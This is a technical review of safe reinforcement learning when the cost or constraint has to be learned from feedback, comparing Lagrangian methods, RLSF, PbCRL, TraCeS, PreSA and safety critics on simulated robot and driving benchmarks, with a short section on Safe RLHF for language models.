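# Safe reinforcement learning with uncertain learned cost or constraint models

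## Constrained reinforcement learning when the cost is not known

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the total reward over a run.

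Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a number separate from the reward that measures how unsafe a state or action is. It is often 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. A designer could subtract the cost from the reward and train as before, but would have to choose how heavily to weight the cost in advance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can tell whether a given weight will produce the desired level of safety before running the training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty may keep the agent from learning anything. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. A designer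 can instead pick an acceptable collision rate and have the training raise the fine until the car meets it.

The usual formal statement of that idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The cost limit is $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that policy $\pi$ produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later steps less weight.

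The limit applies to the average cost, so it is weaker than it may look. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy may still visit a state of very high cost if it does so rarely enough. If a run ends at its first failure and a failure has a cost of 1, the expected total cost without discounting equals the probability of failure, so a limit of 0.20 allows one run in five to fail. Ray and colleagues list stricter versions that cap the probability of the total cost exceeding some value, cap the average cost over the worst runs, or set a separate limit for every state.

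### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method, the common way to solve a CMDP, turns the limit into a price:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any fixed value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on the adjusted reward $r - \lambda c$, so a designer can use a standard algorithm, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes. Meanwhile a second, slower loop moves the price:

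$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 25 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.035, a policy whose average cost is 45 raises the multiplier by 0.7. The multiplier keeps rising while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost drops below it.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* concludes that, in theory, this method reaches the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, because the problem has a "zero duality gap", meaning that the best value of the penalized problem equals the best value of the constrained one. In practice, the multiplier lags behind the cost because it adds up past excesses, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The policy exceeds the cost limit before the multiplier is large enough to correct it, the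 multiplier then grows too large, and both oscillate. Their remedy, borrowed from industrial controllers, also makes the multiplier respond to the present size of the excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report oscillation and frequent violations under both the classical rule and Stooke's, and claim that their own controller reduces violations by up to 74%.

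*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of the classical rule and Stooke's, on eight simulated tasks with two cost limits per task, ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost was above the limit in 11 of the 32 combinations of task, limit and rule. Some of these misses were tiny (25.35 against a limit of 25), but in one the cost was nearly three times the limit (27.47 against 10). Neither rule was consistently better. Spoor and colleagues tried Stooke's rule in only one setting, with the rate-of-change term switched off, so the results are weak evidence about that rule in general. All these agents received the true cost, so errors in a learned cost model can't explain the misses. When an agent with a learned cost exceeds the limit,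 either the cost model or the optimiser may be the cause, and only a comparison with an agent trained on the true cost can distinguish them.

### What may be missing

The discussion so far has assumed that someone has written down $c$, but for many tasks nobody can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but not for every other thing the robot might disturb, such as a wall or an electrical socket. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway, where the safe distance between cars depends on weather, speed and traffic.

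Critics have concluded that constraints merely move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. They conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is assembling. This is plausible, but the learned cost function may still be wrong in situations nobody has checked.

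How a learned model may be wrong depends on what was unknown. This can be the cost of a single step, the cost limit, the dynamics (how actions change the state), or the future cost of a policy.

All the usual kinds of safety data can help in learning the cost of a step. One kind is a failure signal from the environment itself, such as a bumper registering a collision. It needs no human judgement, but a failure has to happen first. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) uses yes-or-no safety signals of this sort and proves that, with high probability, its agent takes only safe actions throughout each episode. The proof assumes that the signal follows a generalized linear model, roughly a weighted sum of features passed through a fixed curve, and real hazards may not fit that form.

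A person labels states and actions as safe or unsafe. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) has the labeller do this between episodes. It uses binary labels on the grounds that people find it more natural to give a yes or no than a number. Labelling everything takes a lot of work, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) shows the evaluator only a selection of the agent's runs and fits a cost of 0 or 1 to the answers.

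Comparisons ask less of the person, who sees two runs and says which is preferable. The standard Bradley-Terry model, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, apply it to costs, gives the probability that someone prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big)$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned total cost of a run and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Only the difference appears in the formula. Add 5 to the cost of every run and each probability stays the same, so no quantity of comparisons can establish whether either run is acceptable. Li and colleagues therefore collect a safe-or-unsafe label for each run too, and treat the label as a comparison with an imaginary run that sits exactly at the limit.

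Demonstrations show what an expert does, and the learner has to infer what the expert was avoiding. In the scheme that Liu and colleagues survey, the agent first plans without constraints and might take the straight path to a goal. If the expert took a detour, the algorithm marks the region the expert skipped as forbidden, replans, and repeats until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. But an expert may skip a region because there was nothing to gain in it. Several combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and most of these methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known.

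A person usually chooses the cost limit, and *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* takes it as given. Li and colleagues instead learn the limit from their labels along with the cost, then shift the scale so that the limit is 0. Demonstrations also give a lower bound on the limit, since the total cost of an expert who respects the limit must lie under it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a car that enters a country with different traffic laws. They make the strong assumption that the agent receives a noisy reading of the limit at each step, and the agent averages the recent readings. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as many visits halve it. The designer can set the working limit on the strict or the lenient side of the estimate. Total violation over $T$ episodes then grows no faster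 than roughly $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per episode goes to zero, although early episodes may break the limit.

Any record of a transition, meaning a state, an action and the next state, gives information about the dynamics, whether it comes from the agent's own runs or from a demonstration. Labels and comparisons add no information about the dynamics beyond the transitions in the runs they describe.

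**The future cost of a policy.** Driving fast towards a bend costs nothing yet. What matters is the expected total cost from here on if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big]$$

A safety critic is a learned estimate of a policy's expected future cost or probability of failure. It is trained on failure signals or a cost model's outputs, collected over runs of the policy, and some methods deliberately train it to overestimate. The critic can be wrong even when the cost of each step is correct, and it goes out of date whenever the policy changes.

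### Lack of data and plain chance

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can remove. For example, a robot that has never crossed a wet floor doesn't know how often it will slip, but it could estimate the rate accurately after ten thousand crossings. Even if it learned that it slips one time in ten, it couldn't predict whether it would slip on the next crossing, because that is random.

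Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, separate chance from epistemic uncertainty in their equation for the dynamics, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + \omega_t$. Here $\omega_t$ is random noise and $f$ is a fixed but unknown function. The agent keeps a set of plausible candidates for $f$, made up of every function within a stated band around its current best estimate, and the band narrows as data come in. Their safety guarantee requires the true $f$ to lie inside this set, a condition called coverage. The same construction works for costs. A common approximation is to train an ensemble of several models on the same prediction task and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Whether the disagreement is large where the models are wrong must be tested empirically.

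Epistemic uncertainty is greatest early in training, so it matters whether the limit must hold only at the end of training or throughout. Stooke and colleagues formulate both problems. The first requires only the final policy to satisfy $J_c(\pi) \le d$, while the second requires every policy along the way to satisfy it, $J_c(\pi_m) \le d$ for $m = 0, 1, \dots, k$. This stricter problem is called safe exploration. Wendl and colleagues adopt it, accepting poor reward during learning but no episode over the limit. The weaker requirement is enough for an agent trained in a simulator, but a robot arm learning next to people has to stay within the limit throughout training, which is why Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost.

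Amodei and colleagues treat a wrong objective and harmful exploration as separate sources of accidents. With a learned cost, the two overlap, because an agent can satisfy the constraint according to its cost model in every episode and still violate the true constraint in many of them.

### Three cost models and three actions

Suppose an agent must choose one of three actions, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.20. An ensemble of three cost models predicts the following failure probabilities.

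| Action | Reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Mean + 1 standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.190 | 0.410 | 0.50 |
| B | 6 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.130 | 0.187 | 0.21 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.03 |

An agent that enforces the best estimate compares the mean with the limit. All three actions pass, and it takes A for the reward of 10. If the designer adds one population standard deviation to the mean as a margin for disagreement among the models, A comes to 0.410, which is over the limit, and the agent takes B. The worst-case rule allows an action only if every model's estimate is within the limit. B's highest estimate is over by 0.01, so only C is allowed.

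A is defensible for a designer who cares about a single attempt. If the three models are equally likely to be right, the next attempt fails with probability 0.19, which is under the limit. But this average treats uncertainty about which model is right as if it were random variation between attempts. Over a hundred attempts, the expected number of failures is about 2, 5 or 50, depending on which model is right, and never about 19. A designer who chooses A and deploys it thousands of times is betting that Model 3 is wrong.

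Model 3 may reflect a real hazard that the other models miss, or it may be badly fitted. The table doesn't show which, but the choice depends on it, because without Model 3 all three rules pick A. The size of the margin is also a judgement. B passes with a margin of up to about 1.2 standard deviations and fails at 2. The result is also sensitive to which standard formula is used for the standard deviation, since dividing by two instead of three raises B's value from 0.187 to exactly 0.20.

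The worst-case rule guards only against errors that at least one model represents. If the true failure probability of C is 0.30, all three rules wrongly approve C. If a fourth model predicted 0.25 for C, the worst-case rule would forbid every action, and the agent would need a fallback that is already trusted. The value of this caution also depends on which model is right. If Model 1 is right, choosing C gives up 8 units of reward to cut the risk of failure from 2% to 1%, even though the limit permits 20%, whereas if Model 3 is right, choosing A leads to failure half the time.

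Data could resolve much of this. The probability of ten trials of A without a failure is about 0.82 under Model 1 and about 0.001 under Model 3. But under Model 3, ten trials would produce about five failures on average. A worst-case agent that must stay safe during training will therefore never run them.

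## Enforcing the best estimate of a cost learned from people

A designer who cannot write down the cost can learn it from people's judgements and then constrain the learned version as if it were the real one. People can usually recognise an aggressive lane change even if they could never write a formula for one, and they need little training to label behaviour "safe" or "unsafe". The learned cost can be used directly in the Lagrangian method, so existing constrained optimisers still work. Collecting labels during training also helps correct errors in the cost model. If the model wrongly assigns no cost to some dangerous behaviour, the agent will drift towards it, and the next batch of labels will expose the mistake. In simulation, agents trained this way have come close to the true-cost baseline on several tasks, and on some they have had fewer violations.

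The objection is that the optimiser receives a single cost estimate per step, with no indication of how much evidence supports it. The harm depends on whether the learned cost is too high or too low, which depends on the kind of feedback. Labels on long stretches of behaviour tend to make it too high, while comparisons tend to leave it too low.

### Labelling stretches of a run

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy produces a batch of runs, and an evaluator watches some of them and labels each segment, a stretch of consecutive steps, as unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. In the second, RLSF trains a neural network on all the labels so far to assign each step a cost of 0 or 1, then updates the policy against that cost using PPO-Lagrangian, which adds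 a Lagrange multiplier to the standard policy-training algorithm PPO.

Labelling by the segment saves work, but the network has to find out which step was to blame. Suppose it gives step $t$ a probability $p(s_t,a_t)$ of being safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$P(\text{segment from } i \text{ to } j \text{ is safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t)$$

Training the network directly to make these products match the labels fails on long segments. An untrained network might assign 0.9 to every step, and over 500 steps the product would be about $10^{-23}$, which amounts to certainty that the segment is unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the prediction already matches it, so the gradient is practically zero even though the network has not singled out any step. Measurements in the paper show the gradient either vanishing or exploding.

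RLSF changes one term. For an unsafe segment the correct probability is $1-\prod p$, the chance that at least one step is unsafe. RLSF uses $\prod(1-p)$, the chance that every step is unsafe. As a description of the segment this is usually wrong, but its logarithm splits into a sum over steps, so training becomes ordinary classification in which each step inherits the label of its segment. The substitute loss is never smaller than the original, so minimising it also puts a ceiling on the original. At its minimum,

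$$p_*(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the state and action appear in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 wherever $p_*$ is below one half.

If a robot crosses an open floor in 100 runs and then clips a doorframe in 60 of them, an evaluator who gives one label per run puts the open floor in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones. The floor's $p_*$ is 0.4, so the learned cost treats harmless floor as dangerous. The collision appears only in unsafe segments and always gets a cost of 1. The learned cost therefore errs only by marking safe steps as unsafe. The paper proves that the learned expected cost of a policy exceeds the true one by exactly the policy's expected discounted number of visits to these misclassified steps, which can't be negative. Any policy within the limit under the learned cost is therefore also within it under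 the true cost.

The proof assumes that every state and action appears in the labelled data, that the labels contain no errors, and that the classifier has reached the exact minimum. A robot with continuous sensor readings will always meet states that nobody has labelled. In those states $p_*$ is zero divided by zero, and the network extrapolates and may well return "safe". The corollary therefore explains why the learned cost tends to be cautious near the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the cost will catch hazards the agent has yet to meet.

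Training also corrects underestimates more readily than overestimates. An agent that overestimates the cost of a region stays away from it and never collects the labels that would correct the error. The paper gives this as a likely reason why agents became overly conservative when only recent labels were kept. An agent that underestimates the cost enters the region and collects those labels, but only after it has done something dangerous. This is acceptable in a simulator but much less so when the agent must also be safe while exploring.

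RLSF selects runs to show the evaluator by their novelty. It reduces each state to a short binary code, so that similar states share a code, and shows a run only if enough of its states have codes that no labelled run contains. The usual alternative is to select runs on which an ensemble disagrees. This requires training several networks, which may all share the same error. Over three random seeds, novelty-based selection with about 1,950 queries did better than random or entropy-based selection with 2,000. The network was also less accurate on novel runs, which is the assumption behind the method. However, RLSF measures novelty from states alone, because including actions made performance worse. It may therefore never show the evaluator a run that covers a familiar stretch of road at an unfamiliar acceleration.

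### Results against the true cost

In the Point Circle task, a simple simulated robot earns reward for circling an area while staying between two boundaries. RLSF's violation rate, the share of steps that incur a cost, was 1.9%, compared with 0.4% for PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. Over a 500-step episode, that is about ten steps out of bounds instead of two. RLSF's return was also lower, at 36.4 compared with 45.3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF because its figures are averages over six seeds, while PPO-Lagrangian's come from its best run.

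Elsewhere RLSF had fewer violations than the baseline but also less reward, as expected from a learned cost that errs on the high side. In Car Circle, it violated the constraint on 0.54% of steps, compared with 0.84% for the baseline, and got about two thirds of the baseline's return. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit, the rates were 0.06% for RLSF and 0.42% for the baseline, and RLSF got about three quarters of the baseline's return.

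These tasks set the cost limit at zero, so every agent with a positive rate broke the constraint. For RLSF, either the policy did not fully satisfy the learned constraint or the learned cost missed some unsafe steps. An agent given the true cost still had a rate of 0.4%, which suggests that the optimiser accounts for at least part of RLSF's 1.9%.

The amount of labelling varied enormously between tasks. Point Circle needed about 890 labels, one per run, which a person could manage. The Goal and Push tasks, in which a robot must avoid obstacles, used a separate label for each step of a labelled run, because contact with a small obstacle is too brief to locate from a label on the whole run. RLSF came close to the baseline on Point Goal, with a return of 24.7 against 26.2 and a cost of 35.1 under a limit of 40. But it requested labels on about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million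 judgements. A script that read the true cost supplied all the labels in these experiments, so they don't test how RLSF performs with tired, inconsistent or mistaken evaluators.

The learned cost also worked on a different robot. The paper learned a cost with the Point robot, using only readings about goals, boundaries and obstacles, then held it fixed while training Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control. On the Circle task, Doggo violated the constraint on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained on the true cost, and its return was 2.00 compared with 2.69. On Goal, where the cost limit was 40, its cost was 37.3 compared with 40.9 when trained on the true cost, and its return was 1.20 compared with 1.45. These results give some support to the conjecture by *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* and others that a cost can be reused, although only the robot's body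 changed, not the task or the hazards, and each figure averages three seeds.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, re-ran RLSF on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and found less consistent behaviour. Its average cost was 1.6 on Point Circle, far below the limit. On Car Circle it was 33.8, with a standard deviation across seeds of 41.7, so some seeds must have gone far over the limit. These results don't contradict the corollary, because its proof requires that a stretch labelled acceptable contain no unsafe steps. RLSF's own labelling rule ensures this, but the re-run labelled a stretch acceptable as long as the total cost so far was under 25, even if it contained unsafe steps. A team that asks its evaluators whether a stretch was acceptable overall, rather than whether anything unsafe happened, therefore can't rely on the corollary to expect a cautious cost.

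### Why correct rankings can give the wrong cost

Comparisons between runs fail in the opposite direction. To address this, Li and colleagues propose Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), which starts from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons and uses each run's safe-or-unsafe label to set the limit at a learned cost of 0.

Fixing the zero point of the learned cost does not fix its scale. Suppose the true limit is 25, and that out of ten runs, eight have a cost of 15 and two have a cost of 100. The average is 32, so the policy breaks the constraint. A learned model that gives the eight safe runs a cost of −3 and the two unsafe runs a cost of +3 classifies all ten correctly and correctly ranks every pair with different true costs. Yet its average is −1.8, which is under the learned limit of 0. Training does little to correct this, because once the model is confident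 that a run is unsafe, raising that run's cost from 3 to 30 barely reduces the loss.

The error matters most when a few runs have very high costs, which Li and colleagues argue is common. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to incur further costs over the next several steps, so high costs are concentrated in a minority of runs and the distribution has a long right tail. The standard model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution and so underestimates the mean, which the constraint limits.

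PbCRL's remedy is a dead zone of width $\delta$ above the limit. For a run labelled unsafe, the standard loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau))$, which mainly asks for a learned cost above 0. PbCRL uses

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)$$

which asks for a cost above $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and a current learned cost of 1, the upward push on the cost is 0.50 instead of 0.27. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, an unsafe run always ends up with a higher learned cost than it would have without the dead zone. This gives the learned distribution a heavier right tail, but nothing in the proof makes that tail match the true one. A dead zone that is too wide simply turns an underestimate into an overestimate.

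During policy training, PbCRL compares the share of recent runs whose predicted cost exceeds the limit with the share that the evaluator labels unsafe, and adjusts the width $\delta$ to reduce the gap. This is useful because predicting fewer violations than the evaluator labels is a clear warning. But the comparison counts a run that exceeds the limit by 1 the same as one that exceeds it by 100, so the shares can match while the model's average cost is still wrong.

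The loss also includes a term that rewards variation among the learned costs, because a policy can learn little from a model that assigns nearly the same cost to everything. On Goal, this term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 and barely changed the final cost. When the term was given ten times the weight, the return fell to 6.5.

### PbCRL against the alternatives

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL with five seeds in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They compared it with a standard Bradley-Terry model, with RLSF, and with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. Each cell below gives the average true cost of an episode, followed by the return.

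| Task and cost limit | True-cost baseline | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 4.8 / 2619 | 4.7 / 2367 | 5.6 / 2494 | 3.3 / 2084 |
| Walker2d, 5 | 4.9 / 3057 | 4.6 / 2659 | 4.9 / 2807 | 3.7 / 2415 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5.0 / 5876 | 4.9 / 5247 | 5.9 / 5948 | 4.1 / 4816 |
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
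| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

PbCRL's average was under the limit on all six tasks, and the standard model's was over it on five. The failure is clearest on Button, where the standard model's average learned cost was −0.5, just under its limit of 0, while the true cost was 50.8 against a limit of 40. The optimiser had met the learned limit, so the error was in the cost model. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed it, because the standard model classified 82% of Button runs correctly and PbCRL 80%.

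RLSF, by contrast, overestimated the cost. On Goal its learned cost was about 90 against a limit of 20, while the true cost was only 8.2. On Button it was so cautious that its return was negative. Li and colleagues attribute these results to labels that covered whole runs. RLSF's own Goal and Push experiments used a label for every step, so the table gives little evidence of how the method performs with such fine labels.

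The width of the dead zone made a large difference on the two tasks where Li and colleagues varied it. On Goal, with a limit of 20, the true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 27.5 with a width of 0.1, 18.5 with a width of 1 and 16.5 with a width of 2. On Push, with a limit of 35, the corresponding costs were 42.5, 40.3, 34.9 and 30.9, while the return fell from 4.2 to 3.0. A width of 1 looks right on both tasks, but a team that can't see the true cost couldn't know that and would have to rely on the online calibration. The online stage as a whole does seem to help, since without it the costs were 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit.

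The heavy tail may not be the full explanation. Li and colleagues measured how far each learned cost distribution lay from the true one. On the three navigation tasks, the agent's true cost was closer to the limit when the learned distribution fit better. On Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for the standard model, whose agent exceeded the limit, and 68.1 for RLSF, whose agent stayed far below it. But in a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0, yet the standard model's agent exceeded the limit and PbCRL's did not. Something other than the distribution's overall shape must have mattered there, perhaps how the model behaved close to the limit.

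In all of PbCRL's robot and driving experiments, a program using the true cost simulated the labels. Of the 20,000 queries, 18,000 were about runs that a PPO-Lagrangian agent had generated in advance. PPO-Lagrangian is the method that trains on the true cost in these experiments, so a team with an unknown cost would have to get its first runs another way. Wrong labels also reduce PbCRL's advantage over the standard model. With 30% of the preference labels wrong on Goal, PbCRL's learned distribution was slightly further from the truth than the standard model's (82.8 against 79.6). That test measured only the learned distribution, not the safety of the resulting policies.

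### The same recipe for language models

Dai and colleagues learned this kind of cost earlier for language models in Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback published in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, it trains a reward model on people's helpfulness judgements and a separate cost model, based on Bradley-Terry, on their harmlessness judgements. The cost model learns from both comparisons and a safety label for each reply. Constrained reinforcement learning then trains the language model using both the reward model and the cost model.

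Li and colleagues ran a small test of PbCRL on the human-labeled Safe RLHF data, with Llama-3.2-1B as the language model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons and 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF. A model trained only for reward won 60.7% on harmlessness, because helpful replies in this data also tend to be harmless. Speed and safety usually conflict in robot tasks, so the language result is weak evidence about how PbCRL handles that conflict. A win rate also doesn't show whether the model met any particular cost limit.

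### When the limit is unknown as well

TraCeS, which first appeared in 2025, learns from an even simpler signal, an evaluator's label of whether a run has been acceptable up to a given checkpoint. The agent knows neither the cost nor the limit. These labels cannot uniquely determine both, because adding the same constant to the limit and to the total cost leaves every predicted label unchanged. Low and colleagues tried learning the two together as a baseline, and its average cost on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 284 against a true limit of 25.

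TraCeS avoids the ambiguity by estimating, at each step, the probability that the run is still acceptable. Once a run becomes unacceptable it stays so, so the estimate can never rise. If the estimate drops from 0.94 to 0.30 in one step, that step multiplies it by $q_t = 0.32$, and TraCeS assigns the step a cost of $-\log q_t$, about 1.14. A step that lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.94 gets a cost of only about 0.01. The costs over the run sum to $-\log \hat p_\tau$, where $\hat p_\tau$ is the final estimated probability.

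The designer then specifies a share of runs that must be acceptable, 90% by default, instead of a cost limit. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log q_t\Big]$$

so it is enough to keep the average total of these costs below $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105. This is an ordinary CMDP constraint, and it is stricter than the stated goal. TraCeS caps the cost of a single step at 7. If one step in a run reaches the cap and everything else costs nothing, the constraint tolerates only about one such run in 66, although the goal would allow one unacceptable run in ten. This strictness protects the agent only if the probabilities themselves are right.

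With simulated labels, TraCeS kept the average true cost under 25 on all twelve tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five of them even with the true cost, so both the strict constraint and a good cost model contribute to TraCeS's safety margin. On Walker2d, TraCeS had a higher cost than RLSF (24.1 against 0.3) and a lower return (2,211 against 2,798), though RLSF knew the limit and used nearly three times as many labelled runs. With 1,000 labelled runs and 5% of the labels wrong, TraCeS's average cost on Hopper was 33.9, although Low and colleagues describe it as robust to moderate label noise. TraCeS produces a measure of uncertainty for each step and uses it to pick runs for labelling. Unlike methods that infer constraints at a chosen confidence level, it does not use this measure to tighten the constraint.

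### Training the policy without a cost model

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, go further and drop the cost model. They argue that Safe RLHF suits language models because each reply is a single decision, whereas a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row and small errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate. Their method, PreSA, uses a fixed dataset of segment pairs, labeled by which segment did the task better and whether each one was safe. It trains the policy directly by making the actions in preferred segments more likely, while requiring the policy's own probabilities to separate safe segments from unsafe ones to a set standard.

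On 17 representative simulated tasks, again with synthetic feedback, PreSA's average cost exceeded the limit on 3, while a version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks exceeded it on 12. These 12 failures are only limited evidence against learned cost models, because the adapted version's optimiser exceeded the limit on 10 of the 17 tasks even with the true rewards and costs, and most of the 12 failures were on those tasks. Errors in the learned models did make the results worse. In the driving simulator, the adapted version's average cost rose from 0.60 of the limit with the true cost to 1.28 with the learned one. PreSA exceeded the limit less often but got about half the adapted method's reward on the BulletGym tasks (0.28 against 0.53).

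Gong and colleagues also prove that the safety score measured on the dataset approaches its expected value as the dataset grows, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ segments. The theorem applies to new segments drawn from the same source as the dataset, but a trained policy produces its own segments. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a policy that is safe on the data will probably stay safe in use.

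Few of these studies use real human labels, and the results with them are more modest. In a test by Low and colleagues, a person judged whether a simulated HalfCheetah had fallen over within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs per seed, the cheetah stayed upright in 67% of evaluation runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simple baseline, but there were only ten evaluation runs for each of three seeds. Gong and colleagues collected human feedback on simulated highway driving. PreSA drove safely in 87% of runs at an intersection and 83% on a U-turn, compared with 70% and 55% for the adapted Safe RLHF. The samples in both studies are small.

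## Safety critics trained to overestimate the chance of failure

A safety critic estimates the chance of later failure and can learn from a failure signal alone, without human labels. It lets an agent reject an action, such as a lean from which a walking robot can't recover, before any cost arises.

A safety critic is least reliable where the agent has little experience. An underestimate there can lead to a failure, while an overestimate usually only reduces reward. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate the chance of failure, using a method they call CSC. However, their training raises the estimates only on average, whereas the agent uses them to judge individual actions.

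### Learning from failures alone

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained an ordinary safety critic, with no deliberate overestimation. The agent first practises an easier task in which failures do little harm. It then learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. If $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, the critic should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

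where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's next action. A failure state has a value of 1, and any other state takes a discounted average of the values that follow. Training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side, called the Bellman target. A fall therefore first raises the estimates for the actions just before it, and repeated updates carry the warning back to earlier actions.

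The discount factor limits how far ahead the critic can flag a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount of 0.7 by default and rejected actions with an estimate above 0.1. An action certain to lead to failure seven steps later would have a value of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$ and be accepted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) makes the horizon explicit by estimating the probability of staying safe over the next $H$ steps. It also stores safe and unsafe experience separately and controls the proportion of each in training, because failures can be rare and their frequency changes as the policy improves.

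To choose an action, the agent draws several from its policy, discards those whose estimated probability of failure is above the threshold, and picks among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout the harder task. The proof assumes that every safe state offers a way to another safe state, and that any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. It also assumes that the critic is exactly right for every state and action it was trained on, and that practice covered everything the agent will encounter later. They make these last two assumptions, which remove the uncertainty that makes the problem hard, only in their analysis, not in their experiments.

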